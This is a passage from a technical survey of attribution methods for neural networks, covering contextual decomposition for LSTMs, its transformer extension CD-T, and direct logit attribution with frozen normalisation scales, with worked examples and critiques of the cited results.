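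Newer work on video and images has the same gap between the state and the output. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) split the final recurrent state of a video model exactly among its tokens, holding the coefficients fixed. Multiplying these parts by the classifier's own weights gave shares that summed exactly to the logit. But the model normalises its final vector, so a token that only makes the vector longer received credit even though it cannot change the logit. They therefore switched to a direction that measures how sensitive the logit is to each layer's contribution, and they describe the resulting token scores as first-order estimates. They also had to return credit to neighbouring tokens to undo the convolution's blending.

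*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) explains the difference between an image's logit and that of a reference image, and it gives the previously frozen step size and input vector their own shares. Where two factors of a product both change, each gets half of the interaction, and where three change, each gets a third of the three-way term. The shares sum to the logit difference up to rounding error, but Kakati and Puhan call this "an accounting property", and their interventions on the model did not have additive effects. The three-word example shows why an equal split can't fix that. With an empty state and a fully open gate as the reference, the first two words each take half of the −1.8 interaction, so the three shares are 1.1, −0.9 and 1. They sum to the output of 1.2, but deleting word 1 lowers the output by only 0.2, and deleting word 2 raises it by 1.8.

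## Contextual decomposition of a phrase and the rest of the input

Splitting an LSTM's output by following its gates involves functions like $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$, where $y_1$ comes from some of the words and $y_2$ from the others. If $y_1=2$ and $y_2=-1$, the output is $\tanh(1)\approx 0.762$. We can split this output by adding the terms one at a time. The shares sum to 0.762 in either order, but their sizes depend on the order. If we add $y_1$ first, it gets 0.964 and $y_2$ gets −0.202. If we add $y_2$ first, it gets −0.762 and $y_1$ gets 1.523.

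Murdoch and colleagues take the average, which gives $y_1$ a share of 1.244 and $y_2$ a share of −0.482. In general, with two inputs,

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

This is the averaging used in the Shapley–Shubik rule from the first section, applied to the terms inside the tanh. Game theorists call the resulting share the Shapley value. An LSTM gate has at most four terms, so there are at most 24 orders to average over.

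Murdoch and colleagues describe their rule as an approximation to Shapley values. The average over all orders is the exact Shapley value for a single activation function, but chaining these averages through the LSTM only approximates a phrase's Shapley value for the whole network. Computing that value exactly would require rerunning the network with many different sets of words present, whereas their method runs it once and averages separately inside each function.

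For the sigmoid, the successive differences sum to 0.5 less than the gate's value, because $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 rather than 0. One of the terms must therefore include the remaining 0.5. The bias term is the natural choice because it does not come from any word.

### Splitting the state in two

Contextual decomposition (CD) starts from a phrase that the user picks, which may be a single word. It divides both of the LSTM's vectors into a part $\beta$ that comes solely from the phrase and a part $\gamma$ for everything else:

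$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

All four parts start at zero, and the method updates them at each step alongside the ordinary forward pass. After the last step, the logit splits into $W_c\beta_T + W_c\gamma_T$, and $W_c\beta_T$ is the phrase's score.

Each gate now receives four terms: the current word, the two parts of the previous state, and the bias. Averaging over orders turns the forget gate into a sum of four shares, one for each term in that order:

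$$f_t = f_t^{x} + f_t^{\beta} + f_t^{\gamma} + f_t^{b}$$

The input gate and the candidate content split in the same way. The shares add up to the gate's true value. Murdoch and colleagues call this linearising, although the shares are still nonlinear functions of their inputs.

Once the gates are sums, the products in the memory update expand into cross-terms, and the method assigns each one to $\beta$ or $\gamma$. While the network is reading the phrase, the old memory splits into

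$$\begin{aligned}
\beta_t^{\text{old}} &= \beta_{t-1}^c\odot\big(f_t^{x} + f_t^{\beta} + f_t^{b}\big)\\
\gamma_t^{\text{old}} &= \beta_{t-1}^c\odot f_t^{\gamma} + \gamma_{t-1}^c\odot f_t
\end{aligned}$$

So phrase content stays in $\beta$ when the phrase or the bias holds the gate open, and moves to $\gamma$ to the extent that other words hold it open. The new content $i_t\odot g_t$ expands into sixteen products. Any product with a factor from outside the phrase goes to $\gamma$, and the current word's terms count as such factors when that word is outside the phrase. The product of the two biases also goes to $\gamma$, which keeps $\beta$ at zero until the phrase begins. The remaining products go to $\beta$.

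Adding the pieces gives $\beta_t^c$ and $\gamma_t^c$, and one last split of a tanh gives the hidden state:

$$\beta_t = o_t\odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t\odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c)$$

Murdoch and colleagues use only the orders that put the bias first because, they say, this improved results. They also leave the output gate $o_t$ whole, because splitting it like the forget gate did not help. Leaving it whole fits poorly with the definition of $\beta$, since words outside the phrase also affect $o_t$ and therefore scale the phrase's score.

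### What CD does with erased content

In the three-word example from the previous section, word 1 writes 2 into the state, word 2's gate erases nine tenths of it, and word 3 adds 1, so the output is 1.2. Suppose the bias contributes 1 to each gate, so that the network keeps everything by default. Word 2 then contributes −0.9 to its gate, and word 3 contributes 0.

If the phrase is word 1, its content passes through the default gate and $\beta$ ends at 2. The −1.8 from the erasure goes to $\gamma$ because word 2 is outside the phrase, so $\gamma$ ends at −0.8. Word 2 alone scores 0, and word 3 alone scores 1. If the phrase is words 1 and 2 together, the erasure happens inside the phrase and $\beta$ is 0.2.

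Each of these splits adds up to 1.2, but the three single-word scores add up to 3 because they come from different splits. In CD, only a phrase's score and the score for the rest of the text are guaranteed to add up to the output. Subtracting the two words' scores from the pair's score gives $0.2 - 2 - 0 = -1.8$, which is the interaction between them. Plain differences assigned this amount to word 2, and gate weighting assigned it to word 1. CD assigns it to neither word and includes it only in the score of a phrase that contains both.

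The score of 2 for word 1 is therefore far from 0.2, the effect of deleting the word. It is closer to what the word would contribute if the other words did not affect the gates. This is sensible to measure for "favorite" in "used to be my favorite", where the word is positive and its context cancels it.

### Tests on sentiment classifiers

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on LSTMs for SST and Yelp. They correlated CD's scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression, reasoning that people treat such coefficients as a gold standard when the regression predicts well. On SST, the regression reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for the LSTM.

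The phrase evaluation uses the SST reviews from the previous section that contain a long phrase of opposite sentiment. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures separation as the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores for positive and negative phrases. It is 1 if the two groups' scores don't overlap.

| | Words, SST (correlation) | Words, Yelp (correlation) | Opposing phrases, SST (separation) |
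|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Additive cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

Leave-one-out replaces a word's vector with zeros and measures the change in log probability. On single words, CD does only slightly better than integrated gradients on SST and worse than the additive cell decomposition on Yelp. Its advantage is clearer on phrases, although plain gradients rank second there after ranking last on words. Integrated gradients labelled 87% of the positive phrases as negative. The method was also hard to set up. The team had to consult the method's inventors about baselines, rescale the scores for each review, and drop about 6% of the Yelp reviews because of numerical problems.

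A related test on Yelp used phrases of up to five words that contain a shorter phrase of the opposite sentiment. In "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Across the dataset, only CD clearly separated positive from negative subphrases.

The third test concerned negation. For a phrase such as "isn't very interesting", they took the CD score of the whole phrase and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates, as we did with words 1 and 2. A method that scores a phrase by adding up its words' scores would always get zero. CD gave clearly different values for negated positive phrases and negated negative ones, such as "isn't a bad film". Leave one out can also score these interactions, but its values for the two groups overlapped around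 zero.

The negation result is the most interesting because it concerns how the network combines words. The others mostly compare the scores with a standard that ignores context. A regression on separate words gives "favorite" the same coefficient wherever it appears, and the SST annotators' label for a phrase doesn't depend on how the LSTM used it. A method that removes the influence of context will do well on such tests even if the network used the phrase quite differently in that sentence. None of the tests edited the text to see whether the LSTM's output changed as the scores implied.

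### Making the interactions a setting

*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) applies CD to a two-layer LSTM that predicts the next word, and lets the user decide which interactions count towards the phrase. Once the current word is assigned to either the phrase or the rest of the input, the two products in the memory update expand into 15 cross-terms. Original CD counts five of them towards the phrase.

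They argue that this throws away too much. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends on "boys", but the network needs "near the car" to tell it when to use that information. If those later words hold open a gate for the plural signal, the original rule removes the signal from the score of "boys". Their main setting therefore returns such terms to the phrase:

| What sets the gate | What passes through | Original CD | Main setting of Jumelet and colleagues |
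|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase or bias | Phrase | Phrase | Phrase |
| Rest of the text | Phrase | Rest | Phrase |
| Phrase | Bias | Phrase | Phrase |
| Phrase | Rest of the text | Rest | Rest |
| Bias | Bias | Rest | Phrase, while reading it |

Both rules assign all other products to the rest. In the three-word example, the new setting applies word 2's gate to word 1's score, which drops from 2 to 0.2. The scores become 0.2, 0 and 1, the same as with gate weighting. If we instead assign the interaction to the word that sets the gate, the scores are 2, −1.8 and 1, the same as with plain differences.

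Jumelet and colleagues use the method to study what determines whether a model predicts a singular or plural verb. They keep only the subject's share of each logit and check whether the correct verb form still scores higher. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb, accuracy rises from 92.0% to 100%. On the simplest singular sentences, it falls from 100% to 73.3%. When every word is counted as outside the phrase, the contribution of the gの biases favors the correct singular verb in 97.3% of those sentences. The model seems to predict a singular verb by default and a plural verb only with evidence from the subject. This is surprising because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text.

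The model also defaults to "he" over "she", though here the default is the more common word. In sentences with two female characters, the full model ranks "he" above "she" only 1.2% of the time. The subject's share alone does so 0.8% of the time, but this rises to 77.2% when the readout's constant bias is added. The result depends heavily on whether we count this bias, which does not belong to any word.

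The order of the terms matters almost as much. Jumelet and colleagues object to putting the bias first, because its share then ignores the size of the other terms and tends to be too large. They noticed how much this mattered only after peer review and recomputed everything with all orders. These are the results on the simplest sentences, where the full model always picks the right verb:

| Accuracy (%) | Bias first | All orders |
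|---|---|---|
| Singular, subject's share | 100 | 73.3 |
| Singular, subject's share without interactions with the bias | 7.7 | 69.7 |
| Plural, subject's share | 100 | 100 |
| Plural, subject's share without interactions with the bias | 65.7 | 100 |
| Plural, gate biases only | 7.3 | 32.7 |

Their general conclusion holds in both columns, since the biases still favour the singular. But one figure changes by 62 points because of a choice about how to divide the output into shares, which changes neither the network nor the sum of the shares. They describe the link between plural subjects and plural verbs as "a strong causal relation", which overstates the evidence. Discarding $\gamma$ at the readout is different from removing the other words and rerunning the model, because those words have already helped set the gates that produced $\beta$.

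### Other networks, and a tree of phrases

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extend CD beyond LSTMs. They first carried over the original rules, but these did poorly on deep image networks, so they changed two of them. In a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, the phrase now receives part of the bias:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}\,b$$

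If $W\beta$ is 3, $W\gamma$ is −1 and $b$ is 2, the phrase gets $3+1.5=4.5$ and the rest gets $-1+0.5=-0.5$. For the ReLU, they drop the averaging and always add the phrase first:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

With inputs of 2 and −1, the phrase gets 2 and the rest gets −1, whereas averaging would give them 1.5 and −0.5. The second formula ensures that the two parts add up correctly, whatever the first formula is. Any method that splits something into only two parts can define $\gamma$ as whatever $\beta$ leaves over, so completeness does not constrain $\beta$.

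They also introduce agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which chooses which phrases to show. A 20-word sentence contains 210 possible phrases, too many to read through. ACD starts with the single words and repeatedly selects every group whose priority is within a set percentage of the highest. It then forms candidates by adding one neighbouring word to each selected group, and ranks them by how much the added word changes the group's score. In their illustration of the resulting tree for "not very good", "very" and "good" join into a strongly positive phrase, and "not" then turns the whole phrase negative.

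Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class evaluated the trees. In one task, they used explanations of two models to pick the more accurate one. The weaker model was a copy of the other with some weights shuffled, which cut accuracy on SST from 85.8% to 79.8%. On SST, the students beat chance only with ACD and ordinary CD, and those two did not differ significantly. So the gain on text seems to come from CD's scores rather than from the tree. The students also ranked ACD's explanations as inspiring the most trust on SST, but people can trust an inaccurate explanation.

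### The phrase's score depends on the other words

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that CD does not isolate what comes solely from the phrase, as it is supposed to, because its formula for dividing a tanh gives the phrase a share that depends on the other input. In the example at the start of this section, $y_1=2$ received 1.244 when $y_2$ was −1. If $y_2$ is 2, the same $y_1$ receives 0.500. ACD's ReLU rule avoids this problem, but its bias rule reintroduces it, because the phrase's part of the bias depends on the size of $W\gamma$.

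To measure the interaction between "not" and "interesting", we subtract their separate scores from the score of the pair. If the score of "interesting" already reflects the "not" next to it, the subtraction removes part of the interaction.

Jin and colleagues therefore average over contexts. They train a language model on the same data and have it write alternative words around the phrase, typically 20 samples for the 10 words nearest to it. Their sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps CD's structure but replaces the rule for activation functions with

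$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ stands for any activation function and the average runs over the values of $\gamma$ in the sampled contexts. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) is simpler and leaves the inside of the network alone. It masks the phrase in each sampled sentence and averages the resulting drop in the model's score. SOC is thus an average deletion effect and not a decomposition at all.

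The experiments compared the methods on an LSTM and BERT, a transformer, using the SST data. They again checked word scores against the coefficients of a linear model, and they checked phrase scores against human ratings of the phrases.

| Correlation | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| ACD's rules | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
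| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients with SHAP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

CD does badly on BERT, where its correlation on the relation-extraction dataset TACRED is 0.005. The third row may be even more damaging, because it shows that on the LSTM, the kind of network CD was designed for, feeding in the phrase by itself gives better scores than CD. The same is true on Yelp (0.79 for the phrase alone and 0.75 for CD), though not on TACRED.

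However, linear coefficients and human ratings of isolated phrases are both independent of context, so averaging a phrase's score over contexts should bring it closer to them. The improvement shows that SCD and SOC better estimate how a phrase usually affects the model's output. It is weaker evidence that they explain a particular prediction better, and Jin and colleagues class their approach as a global explanation, one about the model's average behaviour. If a classifier handles "favorite" wrongly in one odd sentence, averaging over twenty other contexts could hide the mistake.

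### Exact sums and approximate shares

Murdoch and colleagues say that CD "computes an exact decomposition". Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, call it "only an approximation" that can't exactly compute a word's impact on the prediction. A footnote in the later paper shows that the two claims are about different things. When Saphra and Lopez added up the two parts at the logits, the relative error averaged below $10^{-5}$, which is rounding error. They say the approximation is in how CD divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words. Changing words outside the phrase can change $\beta$, although $\beta$ is meant to exclude them.

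CD gives an exact total but only approximates the phrase's sole contribution, which has no single definition once inputs interact. It evaluates the true tanh at several points and takes differences, so the total is exact whatever order the terms are taken in. The word "linearising" may confuse readers because it suggests replacing the curve with a straight line and tolerating some error in the total.

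Saphra and Lopez go on to use the interactions as a measurement. For two sets of words $A$ and $B$, they define decompositional interdependence as the size of the interaction relative to the joint contribution:

$$\mathrm{DI}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

Here $h_A$ is the CD part of the hidden state when $A$ is the phrase. In an LSTM language model, DI was higher for word pairs close in a sentence's grammatical structure than for pairs equally far apart in the text but grammatically more distant. This has been interpreted as evidence that LSTMs build up meaning along grammatical lines.

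They also trained LSTMs on artificial text containing a rule like "either … or", in which an opening symbol predicts a closing one several steps later. When the symbols in between came from a small set of familiar sequences, the models learned the rule faster but failed to apply it to new sequences. The interdependence between the opening symbol and the familiar sequence was high and grew during training, which suggests that the models had learned the two as a unit.

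The size of DI depends on how the rule assigns cross-terms, as Saphra and Lopez acknowledge. For words 1 and 2 in the three-word example, the original rule gives a DI of $|0.2-2|/0.2 = 9$. Under the main setting of Jumelet and colleagues, the two words' scores sum to 0.2, so their DI is 0. Saphra and Lopez compare many pairs under one rule, which is safer than interpreting a single value. Their grammatical result would be more convincing if it also held under a second rule.

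### CD for transformers

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, carry the method over to transformers as CD-T. Linear layers follow ACD's rule for biases. In an attention head, the query, key and value vectors each split into two parts, and the phrase's attention scores come from the phrase's parts of the queries and keys only. Writing $K$, $Q$ and $V$ for these vectors at all positions, the rules are

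$$\begin{aligned}
\beta_{\text{score}} &= \beta_K^{\top}\beta_Q/\sqrt{d}\\
\beta_{\text{weight}} &= \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}})\\
\beta_{\text{out}} &= \beta_{\text{weight}}\,\beta_V
\end{aligned}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. At every stage, $\gamma$ is the true value minus $\beta$. All interactions therefore go to $\gamma$, including the case where other words direct attention to the phrase's content.

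Under the softmax rule, the phrase's attention weights always sum to 1, even if the phrase contributes nothing to the attention scores. Suppose a head's scores for two positions are 3 and 0, which gives attention weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. If none of that comes from the phrase, its scores are 0 and 0, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The rest of the input gets the remaining 0.45 and −0.45, so the two parts still add up to the head's actual weights.

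Hsu and colleagues also adapt the method to search for circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a task. The starting split can now divide any component's output into two parts, not just separate input words. They set $\beta$ to the difference between an attention head's output and its average over a reference set of prompts. Carrying the split forward then estimates how much that head affects later heads or the final answer. They use these estimates to guide the search.

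The search first finds the heads most relevant to the model's output. It then discards any head whose removal improves the circuit, treats the remaining heads as the new targets, and looks for the heads that feed into them. Relevance between heads is the size of $\beta$ divided by the size of $\gamma$ at the target. This ratio ignores sign, so a head that works against the correct answer can also rank highly.

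CD-T was tested on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. In indirect object identification (IOI), a small GPT-2 model completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the second task, GPT-2 picks a year later than a given one, and in the third, a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function. CD-T ranked the heads in the manual circuits above other heads with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. It took seconds, whereas ACDC, which tests the connections in a model by removing them one at a time, often took hours.

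The circuits also reproduced the models' behaviour. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages or with outputs from altered prompts, CD-T's circuits matched the full model's score with fewer heads than those from EAP, a fast gradient-based method. Manual circuits of the same size did better than both. In the abstract, Hsu and colleagues describe CD-T's circuits as "80% more faithful than random circuits", but their test showed instead that the circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, including ones with up to about 60% of the model's components.

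A circuit's score can also overstate how well the circuit reproduces the full model. On the documentation task, the score was the margin by which the correct name beat the best wrong one. CD-T's circuit kept most of the full model's margin (3.24 against 3.66) but answered only 57% of the prompts correctly, whereas the full model answered all of them correctly. A manual circuit with a few heads added reached 66%.

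Hsu and colleagues say that their equations involve "no approximations", but as with the original CD, this is true only of the sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Their appendix describes a fix for numerical trouble in entries where the two have opposite signs. The fix sets one of them to zero and gives the other the total. An entry split into 5 and −4 might become 1 and 0, which keeps the total at 1 but reduces the phrase's share by four fifths.

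*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) independently tested CD-T by putting it and five other search methods into one software library and running them all on the IOI task in GPT-2. Keeping CD-T's circuit and setting everything else to zero preserved the full model's score. Replacing everything else with its values on an altered prompt recovered 89% of the score. CD-T took 25 seconds to run, compared with 55 minutes for ACDC.

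CD-T's fifteen top-ranked components included none of the fifteen attention heads that Seth and colleagues took as the known IOI circuit. The top fifteen did include all twelve of the model's MLP layers. EAP recovered 60% of the known heads on the same test.

This doesn't directly contradict the 97%, because Hsu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, but their result may not carry over to searches that include MLP layers. Seth and colleagues note that their version of CD-T relies on approximations for rotary position encodings and gated MLPs, but GPT-2 has neither, so those approximations can't explain the missing heads. A more likely cause is that CD-T's relevance reflects the size of an effect and not its direction, and an MLP layer can have a large effect on almost any output without doing anything specific to the task.

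## Splitting a transformer's logit among its components

Contextual decomposition carries its two parts through every layer of a network. Direct logit attribution is much simpler because it splits only the last step, in which a transformer turns its final residual stream into logits. It divides a logit among the attention heads, the MLP layers and the embedding, and needs only one forward pass.

The split works because every component adds its own vector to the residual stream. If $r$ is the stream at the last position after the last layer, then

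$$r = e + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} + \sum_l m^l,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The readout normalises $r$ and takes the dot product with the direction $d_w$ of token $w$. With the RMSNorm scale $s$ frozen and the learned gains written as $\gamma$, this is linear, so

$$z_w = \frac{(\gamma\odot r)\cdot d_w}{s} = \sum_{c}\frac{(\gamma\odot c)\cdot d_w}{s},$$

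where $c$ runs over the components. Each term is one component's contribution. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its logits split into 157 terms: 144 for heads, 12 for MLP layers and one for the embedding. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, but the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so we can centre each component separately.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the mathematics behind this for small transformers without MLP layers. They multiplied out the model's matrices until each term was one path from an input token to the logits. The shortest path runs straight from the embedding to the readout. It uses only the current token, so it can only help predict common pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

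Checking that the terms add up to the logit is more useful here than for the telescoping methods, whose totals are correct whatever the intermediate values are. The component outputs are computed separately, so the sum is wrong if a programmer leaves out a layer or uses the wrong gains.

### Splitting a head's share over positions

The output of an attention head is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution splits further. The share of position $j$ is

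$$\frac{A_{nj}\,(\gamma\odot M x_j)\cdot d_w}{s},$$

where $n$ is the last position, $A_{nj}$ is the attention weight, $M$ is the head's matrix and $x_j$ is the vector that the head reads at position $j$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses terms like these to compare what two groups of input tokens contribute to the next token.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses the position terms to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer is not a literal copy. In one example, the text connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another puts only 8% there but contributes 1.3, so a search based on attention weights would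 pick the wrong head.

Their score adds up a head's terms over the passage that contains the answer and subtracts the average level elsewhere in the text. They disabled the top-scoring heads by replacing their query vectors with averages. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 lowered answer quality on a retrieval benchmark from 0.401 to 0, while disabling the 50 chosen by the best earlier method lowered it to 0.292. Recall of memorised facts and performance on simple arithmetic hardly changed.

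Some of this advantage comes from comparing positions rather than from the logits. When Gema and colleagues put plain attention weights into the same formula, the resulting heads lowered the score to 0.148 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention weights picked more damaging heads than logits did. The ranking of individual heads is also unreliable. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten from activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. The logit-based score therefore seems to identify a group of heads that matters, without reliably identifying the heads that matter most individually.

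By the middle of the network, $x_j$ contains information that earlier heads brought in from other words, so a position's share is also not the contribution of the word at that position. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) expands $x_j$ into the outputs of earlier layers, which takes the split further back towards the input.

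The formula also treats $A_{nj}$ as given, so components that directed the head's attention get no credit for doing so. For example, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They can do this only because a head in an earlier layer has recorded at each position which token came before it. Direct logit attribution credits the induction head with the prediction and gives the earlier head no credit for this role.

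### Biases and differences between logits

Biases add terms that don't belong to any word. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 adds a fixed bias vector to its output, which we can either count towards the layer or list separately. Each head also adds a bias to the vectors it reads, and because its attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds the same vector to the stream wherever the head attends. The readout divides these fixed vectors by $s$, so their contributions to the logit vary from text to text. LayerNorm adds its shift $\beta$ after the division, so the shift contributes the same $\beta\cdot d_w$ in every text.

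A bigger problem is that part of every logit has no effect on the probabilities. Adding a constant $k$ to all the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, $e^k$, which cancels. Suppose a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". One component adds 5 to every logit, and another adds 1 to "Mary" and subtracts 1 from "John". If we split only the logit of "Mary", the first component looks five times as important as the second, but it has no influence on the choice, at least while the normalisation scale is fixed.

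It is therefore usually better to split the difference between two logits. The share of component $c$ is then

$$\frac{(\gamma\odot c)\cdot(d_a-d_b)}{s},$$

and the shares add up to $z_a - z_b = \ln(p_a/p_b)$. In the example, the first component now gets 0 and the second gets 2. The price is that the result depends on the comparison token. A component that raises both names above all other words gets a share of zero, although without it the model might not have answered with a name at all. Subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary avoids choosing a comparison token, but it mixes in thousands of words that were never plausible.

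Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, splits a single logit to study why models use words they have just been told to avoid. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer and an instruction not to use that word. It used the word anyway on 624 of them. The clearest difference between these failures and the prompts where it avoided the word was in the last of its 28 layers. On prompts where the model would have given the forbidden word at least 80% of the time without the instruction, the final MLP layer contributed 12.4 to that word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. The final attention layer contributed −0.8 in failures and −1.2 in successes. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups.

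Rana concludes that in most failures, suppression never takes effect in the final layers. That is plausible, but the MLP layer may also have raised the logits of other words by more in the failures than in the successes. Any part of the 2.7-point gap that all words share would not have affected the answer. Decomposing the difference between the logits of the forbidden word and the best alternative would remove this doubt.

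### Why the scale has to be frozen

All these splits must hold $s$ fixed, because normalising a sum does not give the sum of the normalised parts. For example, suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, gains of 1 and a target token with direction $(0,1)$. The final stream $r=(3,4)$ is the sum of $c=(3,0)$ from one component and $(0,4)$ from another. Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}\approx 3.536$, so the target's logit is $4/3.536\approx 1.131$.

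The component $c$ is orthogonal to the target's direction, so its attribution is 0. But if we remove $c$ at the readout and normalise again, the stream becomes $(0,4)$, the root mean square falls to 2.828, and the logit rises to 1.414. The direct effect of $c$ is therefore $1.131-1.414=-0.283$. (We subtract the logit without the component from the logit with it, so the sign is the opposite of that in the first section's formula.) The effect is negative because $c$ makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the contributions of the other components more.

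| | $(3,0)$ | $(0,4)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution with the scale frozen | 0 | 1.131 | 1.131 |
| Direct effect with the scale recomputed | −0.283 | 1.131 | 0.849 |
| Each component normalised by itself | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

Only the frozen version adds up to the actual logit, so the direct effects are not a decomposition, even though each one is correct for its component.

A component's attribution can also be larger than its direct effect. Suppose the two components had each written $(1.5,2)$, half of the stream. Each would be attributed 0.566, half of the logit. But removing either one leaves a vector in the same direction, which RMSNorm scales to the same length as before, so the direct effect of each is 0.

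In general, if $s'$ is the scale after removing $c$, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{(\gamma\odot c)\cdot d_w}{s} + \Big(\frac1s-\frac1{s'}\Big)\,(\gamma\odot(r-c))\cdot d_w.$$

The first term is the attribution, and the second is what it leaves out. This error depends on what all the other components wrote, so it can be large even if the component's own share is tiny. For the same reason, the error differs between a single logit and a logit difference. If all logits have a large part in common, rescaling changes that part by the same amount for every token, and that change doesn't affect the probabilities.

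### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

One way to eliminate this error is to remove the normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each vector with a fixed average over many tokens, which makes the whole operation linear.

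Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the models, so the researchers replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step to let it adapt. They started with the LayerNorms at the inputs to the MLP layers, then replaced those at the inputs to attention, and left the final normalisation until last. They also added a penalty that keeps the standard deviation similar across positions, because the procedure failed on the larger models without it. The whole process took 300 to 800 training steps.

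The table compares the resulting models with the originals and with models that had the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. It shows cross-entropy losses (lower is better) on OpenWebText, the source of the fine-tuning data, and on the Pile, a broad collection of text. The Pile results exclude sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| | OpenWebText: original | Fine-tuned | No LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Fine-tuned | No LayerNorm |
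|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the models without LayerNorm had lower loss than the originals, but only because of the extra training. Their loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than that of models given ordinary fine-tuning, and further training didn't close this gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because it was wildly overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01.

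Baroni and colleagues then measured how far attribution is from the direct effect. They took 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile and computed both numbers for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average size of the direct effect:

| GPT-2 Small | Error of attribution | 95% interval |
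|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero in the last row follows from the algebra, because when $s$ is a constant, $s'$ equals $s$ and the second term of the formula above disappears. The 49% is the informative result, because many researchers had frozen the scale assuming that the approximation was decent. The fine-tuned control still has the error, so the extra training didn't remove it, but the two intervals overlap too much to say that the training made it worse.

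The 49% is an average over heads, so it doesn't mean that each head's share is off by half. It also comes from single logits. Some of the error may be a shift shared by all tokens, which doesn't affect the model's predictions, so the error for logit differences could be quite different.

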